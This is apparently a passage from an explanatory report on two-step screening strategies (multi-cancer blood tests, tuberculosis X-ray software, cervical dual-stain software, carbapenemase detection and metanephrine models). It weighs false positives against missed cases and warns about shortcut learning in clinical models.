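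The reduced sensitivity of 22.4% is a guess based on a different technology. Protein levels and methylation patterns may not lose the same share of their sensitivity when a test is used on people without symptoms instead of hospital patients. For the two-step design, the uncertainty in specificity alone means there could be anywhere from about 190 to 1,730 false positives per 100,000 people. To rank the two strategies reliably, researchers would need to test both on the same people in a screening population.

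Geng and colleagues also suggest Galleri as a possible second test after OncoSeek. That would avoid about nine in ten of the $949 Galleri tests. But because both tests would have to be positive, the two steps could not find more cancers than Galleri alone and might find fewer. The study has no data on how many fewer.

### Imaging as a confirmatory step

Galleri is a single blood test, but screening with it takes two steps. The FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) notice states that a diagnostic work-up should follow a positive result. Nobody starts cancer treatment because of the blood test alone. Counted the same way, SeekIn's design has three steps: a blood test, a second blood test, and scans.

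An earlier study called DETECT-A shows how many false positives imaging can remove. Researchers gave a blood test called CancerSEEK to 10,006 women aged 65 to 75, and it led to the detection of 26 cancers. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* reports a PPV of 19.4% for the blood test alone and 40.6% when combined with a PET-CT scan, which looks for unusually active tissue throughout the body. If the scans identified all 26 cancers, these percentages imply that false positives fell from about 108 to 38. But the PPV could also have risen if the scans had missed some of the cancers.

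NHS-Galleri provides evidence of such misses. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in the next two rounds, compared with about nine expected at the trial's average rate. In 44 of the 54, the cancer was in a place the first blood test had predicted. Many of these people probably already had a cancer too small for the work-up to find, so the blood test was right and the reference standard was wrong. If all 44 cancers were already present in the first round, the work-up missed nearly 10% of the cancers the blood test detected in that round.

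This makes a normal scan after a positive blood test hard to interpret. Stopping the investigation may leave a cancer to grow, but repeating the scans exposes many healthy people to more radiation and worry. More than four in five people with a false positive in the first round had no cancer diagnosis by the end of the third round.

Predicting where the signal comes from helps narrow the search for the cancer. In NHS-Galleri, the first prediction was correct for 87% of the cancers found, and one of the first two was correct for 92.5%. But a healthy person has no cancer to locate, so the search can take a long time. *Early detection of multiple cancers* reports that in the first PATHFINDER study, the median time to a final answer was 57 days for people with cancer and 162 days for people with a false positive. Of those with true positives, 82% had invasive procedures, compared with 30% of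 those with false positives.

If 30% of false positives led to an invasive procedure in every programme, screening 100,000 people with Galleri would lead to about 130 of these procedures, compared with 210 for the two-step design and 2,700 for OncoSeek alone. These figures are rough because the 30% comes from only 57 people, but they show why a second blood test is worth considering when the first has a specificity of only 91%.

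The harms of the work-up in England are less clear. Fewer than 1% of participants in NHS-Galleri had an adverse event related to the trial, and none was serious. But once participants were referred to a clinic, the researchers recorded complications only if a participant or clinician reported them. Other patients may also be harmed, because people with positive blood tests use the same urgent clinics as people with symptoms. According to epocrates, a study by Mann and colleagues (*JAMA*, May 2026) linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis, which it attributed to a possible "spillover effect" of the extra investigations.

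## Pairing a model with a laboratory test

A machine-learning model can decide who gets a laboratory test, or it can check the test's positive results and dismiss some. Both orders follow the AND rule. The number of false positives the second step removes depends largely on whether it measures something new or reinterprets the same measurements.

### Tuberculosis: X-ray software, then sputum

Many people with tuberculosis have no symptoms, so some programmes screen whole communities with chest X-rays. Software scores each X-ray for lung damage that may be a sign of the disease. People whose score reaches the threshold cough up sputum for a molecular test, which looks for DNA from the tuberculosis bacteria.

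WHO (2021) recommends that software may replace human readers of these X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. It doesn't specify a threshold, so each programme has to choose one. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in its updated guideline. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* draws on three evaluations in different populations and settings, and gives accuracy only as ranges because the results could not be pooled across products. WHO has since approved six products after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*.

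Thresholds vary between products because each has its own scoring scale, and between places partly because old tuberculosis leaves scars that the software may flag. In *Potential impact, costs, and benefits of population-wide screening interventions for tuberculosis*, Schwalb, Horton and colleagues (2025) assume that an X-ray is abnormal in 8.5% of people who have never had the disease and in 50.3% of those who have recovered from it. If 1% of the people without tuberculosis had it in the past, about 890 of every 10,000 would need the sputum test, compared with about 1,270 if 10% had. A programme with few sputum tests would therefore need a higher threshold where past tuberculosis is more common.

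Some programmes therefore set the threshold locally. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to do this for one product, CAD4TB version 7, developed during a screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

### The Viet Nam model

Schwalb and colleagues simulated three strategies for screening all adults in Viet Nam every year. Each continued until fewer than about 50 per 100,000 people had infectious tuberculosis, and everyone with a positive final result started treatment.

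| Strategy | Yearly rounds | True positives | False positives | False positives per true positive | Total cost to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular test for everyone | 6 | 555,000 | 2.8 million | 5 | $2.8 billion |
| X-ray, then molecular test | 8 | 578,000 | 1.7 million | 3 | $1.5 billion |
| X-ray only | 3 | 1.17 million | 31.6 million | 27 | $3.0 billion |

X-rays alone reduced tuberculosis fastest, but only by treating 31.6 million people who did not have it. Most of the true positives under this strategy, about 930,000, were people with lung disease but no detectable bacteria, whom a sputum test usually misses. The researchers also tried adding a clinical check before treatment, which they assumed was as accurate as asking about a prolonged cough. This check reduced the false positives from X-rays alone by 90%, to about 3 million.

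The strategies ran for different numbers of years, so their totals are not directly comparable. Per round, the molecular test alone gave about 463,000 false positives and the two-step strategy gave about 215,000, or 54% fewer. The reduction is surprisingly small, since the X-ray is normal in more than 90% of people who have never had tuberculosis.

Most of the gap comes from people who have had tuberculosis before. In the model, the molecular test has a false-positive rate of 0.6% in people who have never had the disease and 4% in people who have. Another assumption is that only 60% of people without infectious tuberculosis can produce sputum when everyone is asked, but that everyone with an abnormal X-ray can. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 people without tuberculosis, of whom 10,000 had it in the past.

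| False positives | Never had tuberculosis (90,000) | Had it in the past (10,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular test for everyone | 324 | 240 | 564 |
| X-ray only | 7,650 | 5,030 | 12,680 |
| X-ray, then molecular test | 46 | 201 | 247 |

Adding the X-ray removes 86% of the molecular test's false positives in people who have never had tuberculosis, but only 16% in people who have had it. Total false positives fall by 56%, close to the reduction in the full model.

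Schwalb and colleagues calculated the two-step figures by multiplying the probabilities of a positive result on each test, which assumes that the tests' errors are independent within each group. Using separate rates for people with past tuberculosis accounts for one important source of dependence. But if the people with the worst scars are also the most likely to have a false-positive sputum test, the 201 in the table could be as high as 400.

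Requiring a positive result on both tests also lowers sensitivity. For people with infectious tuberculosis but no symptoms, the model uses a sensitivity of 67.7% for the X-ray and 77.5% for the molecular test. Multiplying these gives 52% for the pair in each round, which is one reason the two-step strategy needs eight rounds instead of six. Schwalb and colleagues point out that the true figure may be higher, because people with more bacteria are more likely to test positive on both. It could not exceed the X-ray's 67.7%.

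The cost advantage of two steps depends on the price of the second test. With molecular test cartridges at $8 each, the two-step strategy costs about $1.3 billion less than testing everyone's sputum. At $1 each, it would cost only about $120 million less. A programme also can't use the model to choose its threshold, because the X-ray rates do not correspond to any setting of the software.

### Cervical screening: software that reads the second test

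Cervical screening increasingly starts with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Most women with the virus do not have cancer or a serious precancer, so doctors use a second test to decide who needs a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix that often includes a biopsy. One option is dual staining, which colours two proteins, p16 and Ki-67, in cells from the cervix. A cell with both proteins has probably lost normal control of its division. People usually read the stained slides, but software can too.

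*Closing the Automation Gap* (Lahrmann, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Cytoreader-V2. It divides each slide into thousands of small images, and a neural network picks the 30 most suspicious. The system makes 57 altered versions of each picked image, for example by rotating or blurring it, and 30 other networks score every version. An image counts as positive if its average score is high enough and its scores do not vary too much. A slide is positive if it has at least two positive images.

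The largest test used slides from 3,095 women with HPV in California, 218 of whom had CIN3+ (severe precancer or cancer). The published sensitivities and specificities imply the following results.

| Second test | Cases missed (of 218) | False positives (of 2,877) | Women referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pap test | 31 | 1,672 | 60% |
| Dual stain, read by people | 22 | 1,364 | 50% |
| Dual stain, read by software | 28 | 1,214 | 45% |

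The software gave 150 fewer false positives than human readers did, but missed six more cases. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 57.8%, compared with 89.9% and 52.6% for human readers.

A stricter threshold could explain this difference. When the required average score was 30% instead of 50%, the same system had a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 52.0%, almost exactly the same as the human readers. A simpler version, which used only the first network, matched the readers' sensitivity with a specificity of 56.1%, or about 100 fewer false positives. This may be a real improvement, but the researchers compared 24 settings on these women, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

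In a smaller group of 409 women already referred for colposcopy, the software had higher specificity than people did (44.4% versus 34.6%) and higher sensitivity (95.7% versus 89.4%). The difference in sensitivity comes from about three women.

In its 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, the team avoided choosing settings on the test data. Yesil (2026), in *AI Automates Cervical Cancer Triage Across Screening Platforms*, reports that the researchers trained a version called Cytoreader-Fusion on 1,919 cases and fixed its settings before testing it on 9,006 stored cases from four groups of patients. In the main group of 4,996, it had a sensitivity of 88.3% and a specificity of 54.4% for CIN3+. It used the same threshold for slides prepared by two methods, whereas the first version of Cytoreader had needed a separate classifier for each.

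Yesil writes that the software matched expert readers, but gives no figures for their accuracy or for referrals. If 7% of the women had CIN3+, as in California, the software would refer about 49% of all the women. Human readers referred 50% in the earlier data, although that was a different group of women. The evidence so far suggests that the software could replace scarce expert readers, but not that it would greatly reduce referrals. The evidence is also retrospective, so it can't show how doctors would use the results.

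According to *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+*, a 2026 review, American consensus recommendations send women with HPV16 or HPV18, the two most dangerous types of the virus, straight to colposcopy whatever the dual stain shows. A more specific reading of the stain would not prevent any referrals among these women.

### Resistant bacteria: a better first step

Hospital laboratories look for bacteria that make carbapenemases, enzymes that break down some important reserve antibiotics. A technician places paper disks containing antibiotics on a plate of bacteria and measures the clear zone around each disk, where the bacteria have not grown. Small zones suggest resistance, and the laboratory uses a screening rule to decide which samples of bacteria (isolates) need a confirmatory test for the enzyme or its gene.

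In *CarbaDetector*, Muhsal, Cimen and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to make this decision from the zones around eight disks and the differences between them. Genome sequencing, the reference standard, showed that 238 of their 385 isolates carried a carbapenemase gene. They compared the model with a European rule from EUCAST, a committee that sets standards for antibiotic testing, and with a newer French rule.

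| First step | Sensitivity | Specificity | Producers missed (of 238) | Negative isolates sent for confirmation (of 147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European rule | 97.9% | 8.2% | 5 | 135 |
| French rule | 95.0% | 40.1% | 12 | 88 |
| CarbaDetector | 96.6% | 85.0% | 8 | 22 |

The model sent a quarter as many negative isolates for confirmation as the French rule and missed four fewer producers. An extra test between the French rule and the confirmatory test could reduce the number of negative isolates sent for confirmation, but it could not recover the 12 producers that the rule had already missed. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, with errors independent of the rule's, would also reduce the 88 negative isolates to 22, but the laboratory would have to run it on 314 isolates and would miss about 35 producers in total.

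Part of the improvement may come from the extra disks, since the French rule uses only three, but how the disks were read also mattered. With the same eight disks, a simple decision tree missed 25 producers and flagged 20 negative isolates for confirmation. A random forest that also used the differences between zones missed 11 and flagged 18. Muhsal and colleagues then adjusted its threshold to favour sensitivity, which gave the results in the table.

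The model's results on isolates from elsewhere were mixed. In one set of 282, it was slightly more sensitive than the French rule (96.3% against 95.0%) and much more specific (86.1% against 73.3%). In another set of 518, three of the eight zones were missing and the software had to estimate them. There, the model flagged 64 fewer negative isolates for confirmation than the French rule but missed 32 producers instead of 8. It avoided fewer than three unnecessary tests for each additional producer it missed, which is a poor trade if a missed producer can start an outbreak.

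A lower threshold might fix this. If the model's scores for positive and negative isolates followed normal curves of equal width, matching the French rule's sensitivity of 97.8% in that set would reduce the model's specificity from 87% to about 68%. About 49 negative isolates would then be sent for confirmation, still well below the 84 under the French rule.

Muhsal and colleagues deliberately chose many negative isolates that were hard to classify, so all three methods should be more specific in routine work. Producers would also be much rarer there than in this collection, where they made up 62% of isolates. If 1% of 10,000 isolates were producers, the specificities in the table would lead to about 1,580 confirmatory tests with CarbaDetector and 6,030 with the French rule.

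### Adrenal tumours: a model after the laboratory test

A model can also follow the laboratory test. Phaeochromocytomas and paragangliomas are rare tumours, in or near the adrenal glands, that can produce dangerous amounts of stress hormones. The usual first test measures metanephrines, which form when the body breaks down these hormones. It detects the tumours well, but many people without a tumour also have slightly raised levels.

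Se-eun Koo and Soo-Youn Lee studied 20,516 adults who had the test at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul between 2011 and 2024, according to MLO's *Could machine learning be used as a diagnostic aid?*. Of these, 719 had a tumour and 19,797 did not. About 4,990 (25.2%) of those without a tumour had raised levels. Even if all 719 people with a tumour also had raised levels, only about one positive result in eight would have been correct.

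The researchers trained several models to combine the metanephrine results with kidney and urine measurements, medication and other illnesses. At first, this appeared to improve the test's accuracy from good to excellent. But while testing a prototype app, they realised that the models might be using the pattern of missing data. Doctors order certain tests when they already suspect a tumour, so the presence of a result can reveal that suspicion, whatever the result is. Further analysis showed that the pattern of missing data explained much of the improvement.

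A made-up example shows how such a shortcut can mislead. Suppose doctors had ordered a follow-up test for 90% of the people with tumours and 30% of those with false positives. A rule that dismissed every raised result without that test would remove about 3,490 of the 4,990 false positives and miss about 72 of the 719 tumours. The rule would look useful in stored data, but a clinic that used it before ordering any follow-up tests would dismiss every raised result, including those of everyone with a tumour. If the clinic ordered the test for everyone first, the rule would dismiss none.

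MLO's account does not give the number of false positives the real models removed or the number of tumours they missed. Both numbers are needed to judge whether the filter is worth using, and any count that included results from the shortcut would overstate the filter's value. Koo called for validation at other hospitals and careful checks for shortcuts.

Knowing a patient's circumstances could still help. In *Measurement of fractionated plasma metanephrines for exclusion of pheochromocytoma*, Sawka, Thabane and colleagues (2005) used logistic regression to adjust the results for age, because the metanephrine that causes most false positives rises with age. Diet and medication can also affect the results.

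Changing how blood is taken may reduce false positives more than adding a model would. *Case report of a phantom pheochromocytoma* cites evidence that taking blood from seated patients may increase false positives 2.8-fold, and advises having patients lie down for at least 30 minutes first. If that figure is right, a clinic that now takes blood from seated patients could avoid about 64% of its false positives by having them lie down.

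### New measurements and new readings

| Pathway | What the laboratory test or model adds |
|---|---|
| X-ray software, then sputum test | A new measurement: DNA from the bacteria |
| HPV test, then dual stain read by software | A new measurement (two proteins in the cells), read by software instead of people |
| CarbaDetector, then confirmatory test | A better reading of the disks, then a new measurement of the enzyme or its gene |
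| Metanephrine test, then model | A new reading that takes account of other patient data, partly distorted by doctors' suspicions |

In the Californian data, replacing the Pap test with dual staining read by people removed about 308 false positives and found nine more cases. Having software read the same slides instead removed another 150 false positives but missed six more cases. Dual staining provides information about the cells that the Pap test does not, while the software only changes how the same stain is read. The networks classified 97% of individual images correctly, but the system's specificity for CIN3+ was below 60% because many women with stained cells do not have severe precancer.

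A model that reinterprets existing measurements can improve more on the old rules when those rules left useful information unused, as the rules for resistant bacteria did. But it cannot detect what the measurements do not show. Of the eight carbapenemase producers that CarbaDetector missed, six had inhibition zones large enough for them to be classed as susceptible to at least one of the antibiotics that carbapenemases break down. Testing those isolates directly for the enzyme or its gene might have identified them.

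A second test can also share errors with the first, even if it measures something different. The molecular sputum test detects something that an X-ray cannot, but both are more often wrong in people who have had tuberculosis. Schwalb and colleagues suggest sputum culture for people whose molecular test is positive. Culture detects only living bacteria, so it could identify false positives caused by DNA from dead bacteria.

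For the metanephrine models, medication and kidney function could explain why a healthy person's level is high, which the blood level alone cannot do. To measure how much this information helps, researchers could test a model on patients who all had the same follow-up tests, so that missing results could not reveal which patients the doctors suspected were ill before seeing the model's result. Any improvement that disappeared in this test would have come from the doctors' suspicions.
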